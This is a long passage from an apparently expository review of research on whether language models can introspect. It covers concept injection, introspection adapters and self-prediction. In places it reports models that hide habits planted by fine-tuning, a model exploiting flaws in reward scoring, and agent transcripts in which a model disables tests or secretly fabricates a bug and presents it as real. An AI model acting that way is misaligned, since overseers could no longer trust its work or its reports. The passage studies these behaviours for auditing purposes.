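Training could also change the state it is supposed to reveal. Suppose a company rewards a romantic chatbot both for claiming to have preferences and for being truthful. The chatbot can earn both rewards only by having preferences. Its claim would be accurate, but it would be little evidence about the model before training. Perez and Long point out that if the chatbot denied having preferences, the denial would still be informative, because the training could only have pushed the model towards having them.

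Their paper was a proposal, and the experiments that followed have mostly started with states that are much easier to check than desires.

### Learning to explain computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on three tasks, using existing interpretability methods to supply the correct answers.

Researchers trained a model on three tasks about its own processing. In the first, they inserted a direction from the model's activation space into its input in place of a word, and the model had to describe what the direction responds to. For example, it should describe a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" as "city names". In the second, the model had to predict the result of activation patching, such as whether it would still complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France" after researchers swapped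 in activations from "Rome is the capital of". The third used multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: B", and the model had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint.

The scores below are for examples the models had not seen in training. The top row gives a judge model's ratings out of 100, and the other rows give the percentage of predictions that were exactly correct.

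| Task and model explained | Trained copy of that model | Different model, trained on the same task | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing directions, Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Predicting patching results, Qwen3-8B | 64 | 54 | 5 |
| Predicting the effect of a hint, Qwen3-8B | 83 | 58 | 9 |

Before training, the Qwen model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the team had chosen questions so that removing it changed the answer in about half the cases. Training largely corrected this underestimate.

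A model also learned to explain itself from less data than another model needed to explain it. With 0.8% of the training directions, Llama reached 71–89% of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen, learning to explain Llama, reached 24–66% of its own final scores. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model explained the 8-billion-parameter model's activations less well than the smaller model did, even after the team gave it a head start in translating between the two models.

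The model describes itself only in a loose sense here, because Li and colleagues trained a copy of it to describe the fixed original. Training changes a model, which could make the correct answers out of date. The older Llama-3-8B described the newer model's directions about as well as the newer model's own copy did, scoring 77 to the copy's 76. Explainer models did better the more their activations resembled those of the model they were explaining. The advantage of self-explanation therefore seems to come from a shared internal format, which closely related models also have.

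The description task also provides little evidence about a mechanism linking reports to behaviour, because researchers supply the direction, which is not a state shaping the model's writing at the time. The hint task is more relevant because it concerns what the model would do. The hint is visible in the text, but the other model, trained on the same text and outcomes, did 25 points worse, so reading the question was evidently not enough to do as well.

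Li has since turned this approach into a research programme called introspective interpretability, which aims to get explanations from the model people are already using. If a model diagnosed acid reflux because the user had suggested it, the model should report this when asked. Li requires that the model have privileged access, that the explanation match what the model does, and that changing either one change the other. Choosing the training examples is difficult. Anyone can guess that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model could learn to get many such examples right without using any information about itself.

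Planted hints are also an unusually simple cause of behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes in real conversations. An automated investigator searched for odd behaviour, edited the prompt and measured the difference over 30 responses. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The team then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their behaviour. The models' predictions improved, including on prompts from a different source and on the hint task, which the training had not included. Training on full written explanations gave weaker and mixed results.

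Karvonen and colleagues avoid calling this introspection, since a model might predict the effect of an edit from the text alone. They also gave an outside model the same prediction task, with or without help from an activation oracle or a verbaliser, the two attached readers described in the previous section. Neither reader improved the outside model's predictions. The verbaliser's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

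### Learning to detect a planted concept

In concept injection, the experimenter changes only the activations, so the text contains no clues to the injected concept. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to detect injections and name the injected concepts. They added a concept's vector only at the prompt's last token, about two-thirds of the way up the network. In half the detection examples, the model had to name the concept. The rest included prompts that suggested the wrong concept, random vectors and runs with no injection. The team also mixed in an equal amount of ordinary instruction-following data to preserve the models' other abilities.

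Training used 500 concepts, and testing used 121 others. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 detected 0.6% of injections before training. Afterwards it detected 85.5% and named the injected concept on 71.4% of trials. The 32-billion-parameter version detected 95.5% and named the concept on 71.2% of trials. None of the seven models reported an injection when there was none. The method worked less well on some models, and Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections.

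The model had to name a concept that was neither in the text nor among its training concepts, so a memorised self-description can't explain these results. When asked about a different concept from the one injected, Gemma 2 9B still named the injected one 89% of the time.

The skill also transferred poorly to vectors whose directions differed from those used in training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made new vectors by other methods, scaled them to the usual length and compared their directions with those of the training vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Gemma detected 64–96% of the vectors made by methods with a similarity of about 0.7 or more, but only 1–9% of those made by methods below 0.3. They conclude that training had produced a detector for certain directions rather than a general sense that something was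 wrong. This may be partly because the training examples rewarded the model for denying that a random vector was an injection, and an unfamiliar kind of concept vector may resemble a random one.

Detecting a vector also didn't help the models resist it. When the team used vectors to push Gemma towards wrong answers to factual questions, it gave the wrong answer 14.1% of the time before the detection training and 39.6% after. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 83% to 13%, and raised the share of harmful requests that the larger Qwen model complied with, without any steering, from 1% to 23%.

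In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) showed small Llama models ten sentences, injected a concept during one of them and trained the models to say which one. The accuracy of the smallest model, with one billion parameters, rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%, averaged over layers and injection strengths. To test whether the training transferred to a question the models had not been trained on, they then asked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection.

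On this question, the small model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Hahami and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the model has a general ability to read its own activations, but the version best at locating injections scored only 47.8%. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100% at the most favourable layer and strength, so some of the skill did transfer, but the averages show that it didn't transfer reliably.

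### Learning to describe what fine-tuning changed

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report habits acquired in training. These habits are stored in the weights, unlike an injected concept, which lasts for one conversation. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of versions of the same model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known habit, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter that made any of these versions describe its own habit when attached to it.

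The adapter has to use how each version's altered weights change the activations. It can't memorize one answer, because the correct answer to the same question differs between versions.

The team tested the adapter on 56 models from AuditBench, an existing benchmark of models with hidden habits. AuditBench's developers had used different training methods and had also trained the models not to disclose their habits. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their habit correctly at least once. An automated investigator identified the habit 59% of the time using the adapter, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. Another test model had learned habits that exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in training. It disclosed 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and two without it, but it never stated the aim that connected them.

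Shenoy and colleagues also found that a model with none of the habits used in training often claimed to have one. So the adapter has learned both to draw on the model's state and to give the kind of answer that was usually right in training, and a single answer doesn't show which of these produced it.

The team thinks the adapter brings out information the models could already almost state, partly because adding one trained vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. This would fit what Atkinson and colleagues found. Their models began to describe their preferences without being trained to describe themselves, though long after they had learned to act on those preferences.

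Developers often want to know about changes that nobody intended. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and measured how each one's responses to harmful requests differed from those of the original model. They trained adapters to describe these differences, and the adapters also worked on new models and new categories of harm. Adapters that received the original model's computation and the fine-tuning's contribution as separate inputs generally did better than the usual kind. The fine-tuned model doesn't have this comparison by itself because it has no record of how it used to behave.

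### Training the reflection and testing the behaviour

The methods so far train a model's reports, which are then tested for accuracy. Counterfactual reflection training, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, trains what a model would say about its situation, and the test is instead whether the model's behaviour changes.

Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin ten thousand tasks and stopped it at a random point in each. In some cases it had already done something wrong, such as disabling the code under test to make a failing test pass. In others it was about to have the opportunity to do something wrong, and they chose the rest at random. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

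To write the answers, they showed Haiku twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, and asked for a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task. They then deleted the principles and trained Haiku to produce the reflection without them. If *c* is the conversation up to the interruption, *q* the question and *r* the reflection, training reduces

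L = −log p(r | c, q)

The tests measure something else, which is how the model continues *c* when nobody asks *q*.

This tests for a shared cause because the activations over the preceding text *c* are the same whether a reflection question *q* or an ordinary next step follows. Training could make the reflection more likely by changing only how the model responds after reading *q*, which would leave its uninterrupted behaviour the same. But if training makes the activations over *c* carry more information about honesty, that behaviour should change too, because the model's next ordinary step also draws on those activations.

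The model's behaviour did change in two tests. In one, it had to summarise its progress after a transcript in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting this) to 1 (presenting the fake bug as real), its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other, a system prompt gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because it more often refused and told the user about the instruction.

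Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the J-space while the model read the test conversations, before it wrote anything. The team removed the vectors for such words, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second, from both the trained and the original model:

| Average score (lower is more honest) | Original model | Original, vectors removed | Trained model | Trained, vectors removed |
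|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the fake-bug test, removing the vectors took away most of the improvement and left the original model unaffected, so the change in behaviour depended on the representations that training had strengthened. The other test gives weaker support. Removing the vectors also made the original model more deceptive, and removing them from both models only reduced the trained model's advantage from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement in that test must have come through other contents of the J-space or changes that the lens doesn't detect.

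Gurnee and colleagues didn't ask for reflections in these tests, so they didn't check whether removing the vectors would change the reflections too. Given how the team found the vectors, the reflections probably depend on them as well, but this is an inference from their other experiments.

The reflections set out what Haiku *should* consider, and its internal states then moved towards them. The training did not teach Haiku to describe what it had been thinking. It deliberately used the effect Perez and Long warned about.

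### A narrow detector or a memorised description

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can do well on the training task without gaining general access to its own states. Training may only teach the model to detect one kind of change, as it seems to have done with Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models, or teach it a description of itself that happens to be true.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives an example of how easily such descriptions can arise. It trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 prompts with arbitrarily chosen words, then asked the model what its first word would be. Although the model had never seen this question, it learned to answer with the trained words. Its answers may have depended on its tendency to say those words or only on a learned association between each prompt and its word, and the correct answer is the same in both cases.

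An experimenter can test whether a self-description follows the internal state or was memorised by changing the state after the self-report training has finished and asking again. A memorised description would stay the same. The introspection adapter does reasonably well on this kind of test, since the same adapter produces different and often correct descriptions when attached to models with new habits.

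A narrow detector is harder to rule out, but it would still make a model's reports depend on its internal state. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiments, the injected vector changed both what the models wrote and what they reported, while the input text stayed the same. An ordinary transformer can therefore learn to report at least one kind of internal state without a change to its architecture. If the models learned only a narrow detector, this result implies less about other states, particularly those that researchers did not inject.

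A detector for one family of vectors could handle new concepts and new wordings of the question, so success with either would not answer the objection. Stronger evidence would be a model trained only on injected concepts that could also report a different kind of state, such as whether it had chosen a rhyme before starting a line. The report would have to change with the choice while the text stayed the same, and a second model with the same training should do worse when it sees only the transcript. Li lists transfer from one kind of explanation to another as an open problem, and Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each of their three tasks.

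## Does the access have to be direct?

When training gives a model a detector for one kind of planted vector, the model's reports depend on its internal state, but many researchers wouldn't call that introspection. Others would count much less than this as introspection. Researchers disagree about whether any model has the mechanism partly because they disagree about what counts as having it, especially how direct the model's access to the state it describes has to be.

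### A temperature estimated from a sentence

Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition is the most permissive. It requires a causal link between a state and an accurate report of it, but that link may run through text that anyone can read.

Their example is sampling temperature. If the network gives token *i* the score *z*<sub>i</sub>, the sampler draws it with probability

P(i) = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

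A low temperature *T* concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. People have no such setting, so a model can't answer a question about it by copying human self-descriptions. Training can't supply the answer either, because users can change the temperature for each conversation.

Comșa and Shanahan ran Gemini 1.0 Pro at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5, within a range of 0 to 2. They asked it to write a short sentence about elephants, judge its own temperature from that sentence, and finish with a one-word answer. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5 it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for "love hidden in quivering scents", remarked on the unconventional imagery, and answered "HIGH".

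The causal chain in these examples is easy to follow:

temperature → style of the sentence → reasoning about the style → answer

Comșa and Shanahan think that makes the answer introspective. They point out that a model could do the same reasoning in a hidden monologue and show the user only the conclusion. Gemini's answers about its temperature varied a good deal, and they offered the examples to clarify a concept. They didn't measure accuracy, and they don't claim that Gemini usually gets its temperature right.

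### A sentence the model didn't write

Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply and let the model continue it. Kind (2025), in *Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection*, uses this to challenge the temperature example. Suppose a model is running at a high temperature, but someone has already filled in the plain sentence about elephants and the reflection on how plain it is, so the model only has to add the last word. It will probably add "LOW", which is true of whatever wrote the sentence but false of the model.

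Comșa and Shanahan had noticed a version of this problem. Any language model can be given another model's conversation and continue it as if it had written the earlier replies itself. This is related to Zakharova's worry about whether a chatbot persists through a conversation. Comșa and Shanahan partly addressed the problem by asking for the sentence and the verdict in a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity. That doesn't help with Kind's example, because the borrowed text is inside the response.

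Kind proposes a stricter test. The experimenter fixes all the text, including anything the model has supposedly written, and lets the model produce a single token. If the internal state varies, that token has to vary to match it. Kind doubts that any report of temperature could pass, since temperature acts only when the sampler draws a token. The formula shows why. If "HIGH" and "LOW" are the only possible answers, then

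P(HIGH) = 1 / (1 + exp((z<sub>LOW</sub> − z<sub>HIGH</sub>) / T))

For a given model, the scores depend only on the text. Raising the temperature *T* moves the probability towards one half but never past it. With the plain sentence, the model favours "LOW" at every temperature but gives that answer less often at higher ones.

A language model has no internal access to its temperature setting and can only try to infer it from samples of its own writing.

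### What an outsider could do as well

Song and colleagues object to the lightweight definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the reading and asks if they have a fever. The person's answer is accurate, and their body temperature caused it, but they have only read a thermometer, which the experimenter could have done just as well.

Their own definition requires a process that is more reliable than any process a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. This comparison matters in practice because asking a model about itself has no advantage over asking an outside evaluator if another model could reach the same answer from the same transcript.

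They tested the temperature example on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the models Comșa and Shanahan used were no longer available. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). The temperature ranged from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Whatever the temperature, every model nearly always answered "HIGH" after writing a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often for the imaginary animals than for elephants.

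Song and colleagues then asked all four models to judge the temperature behind each sentence written at 0.5 or below, or at 1.5 or above. Models did no better when reflecting on a sentence they had just written than when judging another model's, and none of the methods beat guessing.

That last result is a problem for the example even under the lightweight definition, because that definition requires accuracy. Gemini 1.0 Pro may have been right in the elephant example, but a procedure that follows the requested style and ignores the setting will be right mostly when the two happen to agree. The result doesn't undermine the definition itself, because a model that guessed more accurately could still satisfy it.

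### How much may the outsider see?

Researchers who compare a model with an outsider differ widely in what they let the outsider do. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, let the outsider see only the model's input and output text. They say a model has "strict privileged access" to something if the model can recover it, because its internal states encode it, and such an observer can't reliably do so. Li's outsider is another model with equal resources, which can also run the first model and observe its outputs. Song and colleagues seem to let the outsider look inside the network, because they count introspection as useful where an outsider would need a probe that takes a lot of computation.

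Requiring direct access can change whether a model passes a test of introspection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations during one of them, and asked it which sentence that was. When they added a strong vector at the bottom of the network, the model chose correctly 89.6% of the time. An observer who had only the text would be right one time in nine by guessing, so the model easily passes a test that only requires it to beat that observer.

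A simple probe did better than the model. It read the activations little more than a third of the way up the network and found the altered sentence 99.1% of the time. If the outsider in Song and colleagues' definition may use such a probe, the model's answer doesn't count as introspection, because the probe is more reliable and takes less computation. However, the probe first had to learn from 288 trials with known answers. Having those trials arguably counts as special knowledge of the situation, but the definition doesn't settle whether it does.

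Even before OLMo had any training, a probe could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the network's design alone spreads traces of an injection to later tokens. A model could learn to report such obvious traces without access to anything else about its processing.

Aoki and colleagues show that a stricter test can undermine a positive result. An earlier experiment had shown models sentences with labels computed from their own activations, then asked them to write a new sentence that fit a given label. The activations changed as requested, which suggested that models could control their internal states. But if a label went with morally good sentences, a model could succeed by writing something kind. Aoki and colleagues had four open models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and showed them only a score computed from their activations. With the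 words fixed, any control the models had over their activations was small and inconsistent.

### True reports by the wrong route

Keeping the text fixed stops a model from learning about itself by reading, but a true report can still miss the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe how this happens. An experimenter changes a state and the report changes to match, so the report appears to depend on the state:

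intervention → state → report

But the intervention may have produced the two changes separately:

state ← intervention → report

Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The training may have given it a tendency to take risks and, separately, a stored belief that it takes risks. In that case, the model would still call itself a risk-taker if the tendency disappeared. Similarly, a hint in a prompt could influence a model's answer and also make the model mention the hint, without its effect on the answer causing the mention.

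A model's stored description of itself can be accurate for years, just as someone who has read about a common bias can correctly guess that they have it. Morris and Plunkett worry about unfamiliar situations, because training can't store a true description of how a model will behave in every one of them. A report that depends on the state itself is more likely to stay accurate in those situations.

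Song and colleagues' definition doesn't clearly exclude stored descriptions. An outsider might have to watch dozens of choices to learn that a model takes risks, while the model can retrieve that fact at once. Its report could therefore be more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with the same effort, even if the report had no connection to the model's preference for risk. So comparing the model with outsiders doesn't test whether its report is grounded in that preference.

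To rule out bypassing, an experimenter needs an intervention that can produce a true report only through the state. Morris and Plunkett thought that concept injection came closest. A vector for "bread" could directly make a model talk about bread, so naming the concept is weak evidence. But nothing about bread should directly make a model say that someone has tampered with it. They later added that a model might still say "yes" just because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept. The discussion under their post produced a sharper test than Lindsey's reworded prompt. The experimenter tells the model that some trials contain thoughts about one topic, then injects a different one. If the injection only pushes the model to talk about the injected topic, that push now favors answering "no".

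Researchers can also look for the shared cause inside the network, as Atkinson and colleagues do when they ask whether a model's choices and its descriptions of them rely on the same components.

A model's report can depend on the right internal state but describe it at the wrong time. *Don't Ask* (2026) studied models that rate their own emotional states with a number. Steering a model along a direction for an emotion changed the rating as expected, which satisfies the causal part of the lightweight definition. But the question itself changed the state, and the rating mostly matched the state after that change, so it is of little use for learning what the state was before the question.

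### Representing a state as a state

Lindsey sets four conditions. The model's description of its state has to be accurate and grounded. The state has to influence the description internally, which excludes the temperature example and also a model that infers a user has jailbroken it (talked it out of its rules) from the strange things it has been writing. The description also has to come from a metacognitive representation, a second-order representation of the state. In his "love" example, the model would have to represent something like "a thought about love".

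Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition, from asking models whether they notice an unexpected thought. The model may register very little, perhaps only that something is unusual for the context. He suggests that the mechanism might be an anomaly detector that responds when activations differ from those expected in that context.

Lindsey and his critics disagree about whether an anomaly detector would be enough. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, adopt Lindsey's conditions and reject the idea that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspective as long as the report is grounded and internal and doesn't simply translate the change into an answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?*, by contrast, treats generic anomaly detection as a rival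 explanation.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* defines introspection as privileged access combined with second-order computation. Privileged access alone is too weak a criterion, because everything a language model does uses its internal states. For example, a model judging whether a film review is positive uses its own representation of the review's tone, which is not usually called introspection.

The paper explains what is missing by comparison with programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for example by storing 95 under the name "total" and then printing it. Some languages also allow *reflection*, in which a program obtains descriptions of its own contents and acts on them. A reflective program could find out that it has a variable called "total" that holds a whole number. Language models certainly use their internal states as an ordinary program uses its values, and the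 question is whether they also represent those states as a reflective program does.

Accurate reports can't answer that question, as a simple rule shows. Injecting a vector often makes an activation longer, so a network could contain the equivalent of this:

if ‖h‖ > τ, write "my activations were altered"

Here ‖h‖ is the length, or norm, of the activation and τ is a fixed threshold. The rule could detect injections very reliably, through a direct causal path that no outsider could trace from the text. But nothing in the rule represents an activation as an activation. The paper compares it to an old thermostat's bimetallic strip, which bends as the room warms. The philosopher William Ramsey argues that calling such a part a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable relay does, and for the strip it adds very little.

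The same paper suggests what better evidence would look like. A feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. The feature should also respond to the abnormality itself, not just to a cue that usually comes with it, such as the length of the activation. Researchers could check this by testing the feature on long, unaltered activations and on altered activations that aren't long. But the paper offers no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

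### The same cases under each standard

The four definitions classify the same cases differently. The table's columns follow the order above, from Comșa and Shanahan's definition to the one in *Can LLMs Introspect?*.

| Case | Accurate and causally linked | More reliable than an outsider | Accurate, grounded, internal and metacognitive | Privileged and second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini reports reading its poem aloud | No | No | No | No |
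| A model correctly infers its temperature from its own sentence | Yes | No | No, because the route is the text | No |
| A model repeats a stored, true belief that it takes risks | No, if the belief bypasses the preference | Arguably yes | No, because it isn't grounded | No |
| The threshold rule correctly reports tampering | Yes | Only if the outsider can't measure the norm | Doubtful on the last condition | No |
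| A model notices a planted concept before mentioning it | Yes, unless it bypasses the state | Depends on what the outsider may see | Only indirect evidence for the last condition | Privileged, but not shown to be second-order |

Much of the disagreement about temperature is about wording. Everyone accepts that the setting affects the sentence and the sentence affects the verdict, but they disagree about whether to call the result introspection. Lindsey's preference for "self-modelling" over "introspection" when a model predicts its own behaviour is also a choice of words. The dispute about anomaly detection is partly about wording too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that a phrase like "introspective awareness" encourages readers to think that models inspect themselves in the strong sense, though it doesn't accuse the researchers it criticises of claiming this.

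Experiments can test how well a model judges its own temperature and whether another model judges it equally well, and Song and colleagues answered both questions for four models. Experiments can also test whether a report of tampering depends on the altered state or bypasses it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by two of Song's co-authors, accepts that concept injection demonstrates privileged access, so the sides are closer on that point than their definitions suggest.

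Experiments can also test the threshold rule, and the evidence so far is mixed. Zou and colleagues asked three open models which of ten tokens they had altered, with "none" as another possible answer. The models often found injected concepts but did worse than chance with random vectors of the same length, so the size of the disturbance can't explain their success. Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo could locate random vectors too. With injections at a somewhat higher layer, it located 32.6% of them and 42.8% of concept vectors, compared with 11.1% for guessing. OLMo had no "none" option, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since a model that must choose a sentence can use a faint trace that it would otherwise ignore.

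## Do a model's statements about language follow its own use of language?

Researchers can set a model's internal state precisely by injecting vectors, but a model in ordinary use never encounters an injected vector. Grammar offers a more natural test. A language model has learned which sentences to write, and it can usually also say whether a sentence is good English. Researchers can measure both abilities and check whether what a model says about language depends on how it uses language.

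### A grammar made of probabilities

A language model has no rulebook that a researcher could open and read. Its grammar shows in the probabilities it gives to sentences. The network gives each token *w* a probability based on the tokens before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole sentence:

log P(S) = Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(w<sub>t</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>t−1</sub>)

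This number alone is a poor measure of grammaticality. According to *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), the probability of a grammatical sentence depends mainly on how likely its message is, and that of an ungrammatical sentence depends mainly on the message of the nearest grammatical one. An ungrammatical sentence about the weather can therefore be more probable than a grammatical one about medieval drainage. To get around this, linguists use minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in a single feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". Both sentences convey the same message, so most of the difference in probability comes from the error.

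Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, measured models' preferences within such pairs in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities of the sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S<sub>1</sub>) − log P(S<sub>2</sub>)

For the stated measure, they asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", numbered the two options, and recorded the model's probabilities for answering "1" and "2". To cancel any bias towards one position, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results:

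ΔMeta = ½ [ log( P<sub>a</sub>("1") / P<sub>a</sub>("2") ) + log( P<sub>b</sub>("2") / P<sub>b</sub>("1") ) ]

P<sub>a</sub> is the model's probability when S<sub>1</sub> comes first, and P<sub>b</sub> when it comes second.

In an example with invented numbers, a model gives "are" a probability of 6% and "is" 1% after "The keys to the cabinet". If "on the desk" is equally likely after either verb, its probability cancels out and ΔDirect is ln(0.06/0.01), or about 1.8. When the correct sentence comes first, the model answers "1" with a probability of 70% and "2" with 20%, which gives ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. When the correct sentence comes second, the model answers "2" with a probability of 40% and "1" with 50%, which gives ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. The average of these two values, ΔMeta, is about 0.5, so the model prefers "are" on both measures.

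This agreement isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because any competent model prefers "are", and a model trained on text about English grammar can state this without drawing on its own use of language. Pairs on which models differ are informative. Suppose ΔDirect on a harder pair is 0.1 for this model and 2.0 for another. If the model's stated judgement depends on its own grammar, that judgement should be weak too. If it depends on general information about English, the judgement could be strong and match the other model better.

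### Judgements that fit other models just as well

Song, who also led the temperature tests, used the same standard of privileged access to test models on grammar. The team used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in their random seed. From 1,048 minimal pairs, they analysed the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest. They correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model.

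The models scored above chance both when asked for judgements and when measured directly by their probabilities, so they could evidently follow the questions. But the two measures often favoured different sentences. Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate on the direct measure, while larger ones were more accurate when asked. If a large model simply based its judgements on its probabilities, the judgements could hardly be more accurate than the probabilities.

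A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of closely related models. They matched its own probabilities slightly better than those of models from other families, by 0.03, but this difference disappeared when Song and colleagues controlled for how similar the models' direct preferences were.

That adjustment needs some care. If A's judgements were a noisy copy of A's own preferences, they would also match B's preferences to the extent that B resembled A:

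r(Meta<sub>A</sub>, Direct<sub>B</sub>) = r(Meta<sub>A</sub>, Direct<sub>A</sub>) × r(Direct<sub>A</sub>, Direct<sub>B</sub>)

So even judgements that came entirely from a model's own grammar would show no extra advantage after an adjustment for similarity. The drop in correlation when a model's judgements are compared with the direct preferences of a model from another family is better evidence. The team's regression results imply that the direct preferences of models from different families correlated at only about 0.2 on these pairs. If a model's judgements were a noisy copy of its own preferences, the correlation should therefore have fallen by about four-fifths, but it fell only from about 0.13 to 0.10. Most of what the judgements captured must have been information about English that the models shared.

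The team found the same pattern in a simpler task, choosing which of two words better continued a text. Even when the text was a random string of words such as "click bachelorhood cannon fodder", where there is no right answer for the models to agree on, a model's choices did not match its own probabilities better than they matched other models' probabilities.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, five of the team's eight wordings asked about English, and only three asked which sentence the model itself would produce. A model that tends to write "the keys to the cabinet is" should still call it ungrammatical when asked about English, so a correct answer would conflict with the model's own usage. Second, sentence probability may be the wrong measure of a model's grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) instead computes acceptability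 scores from a model's hidden states, and stated judgements could depend on those states without following the probabilities.

Still, the result fits the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied an adjective without the word "adjective" entering its J-space. Using a rule and making a statement about it seem to rely on partly separate information.

### Predicting one's own answer

Models do better when they are asked about their own short answers and have been trained on such questions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) put a prompt inside a hypothetical question. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were given the text "Near the summits of Mount" to complete. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The team then ran the original prompt separately to see how the model actually responded.

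Before training on questions about their own behaviour, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. They were then trained on 30,000 such questions and tested on new sets of prompts, though with the same kinds of question. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To find out whether the models had learned anything an outsider couldn't, the team trained a second model on the same facts about the first:

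| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

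The trained models' predictions also came to reflect how often they gave less likely answers, although their training examples included only the most likely one. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character of its answer 70% of the time. On a test of this kind, training a model on its own behaviour cut the average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while a model trained on another model's behaviour only reached 21.3.

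Another experiment comes closer to the causal test for a grounded report. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. This also changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A memorised self-description would have continued to match the old behaviour.

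The team suspects that the models simulate themselves. Given the text about Mount, a model's middle layers may arrive at "Fuji", as they would when completing the sentence, and later layers may then extract the "u". The prediction would then depend on the model's dispositions, because it would come from the same computation that normally produces the answer. GPT-4o can't predict Llama's answers this way, because its own layers might produce a different mountain.

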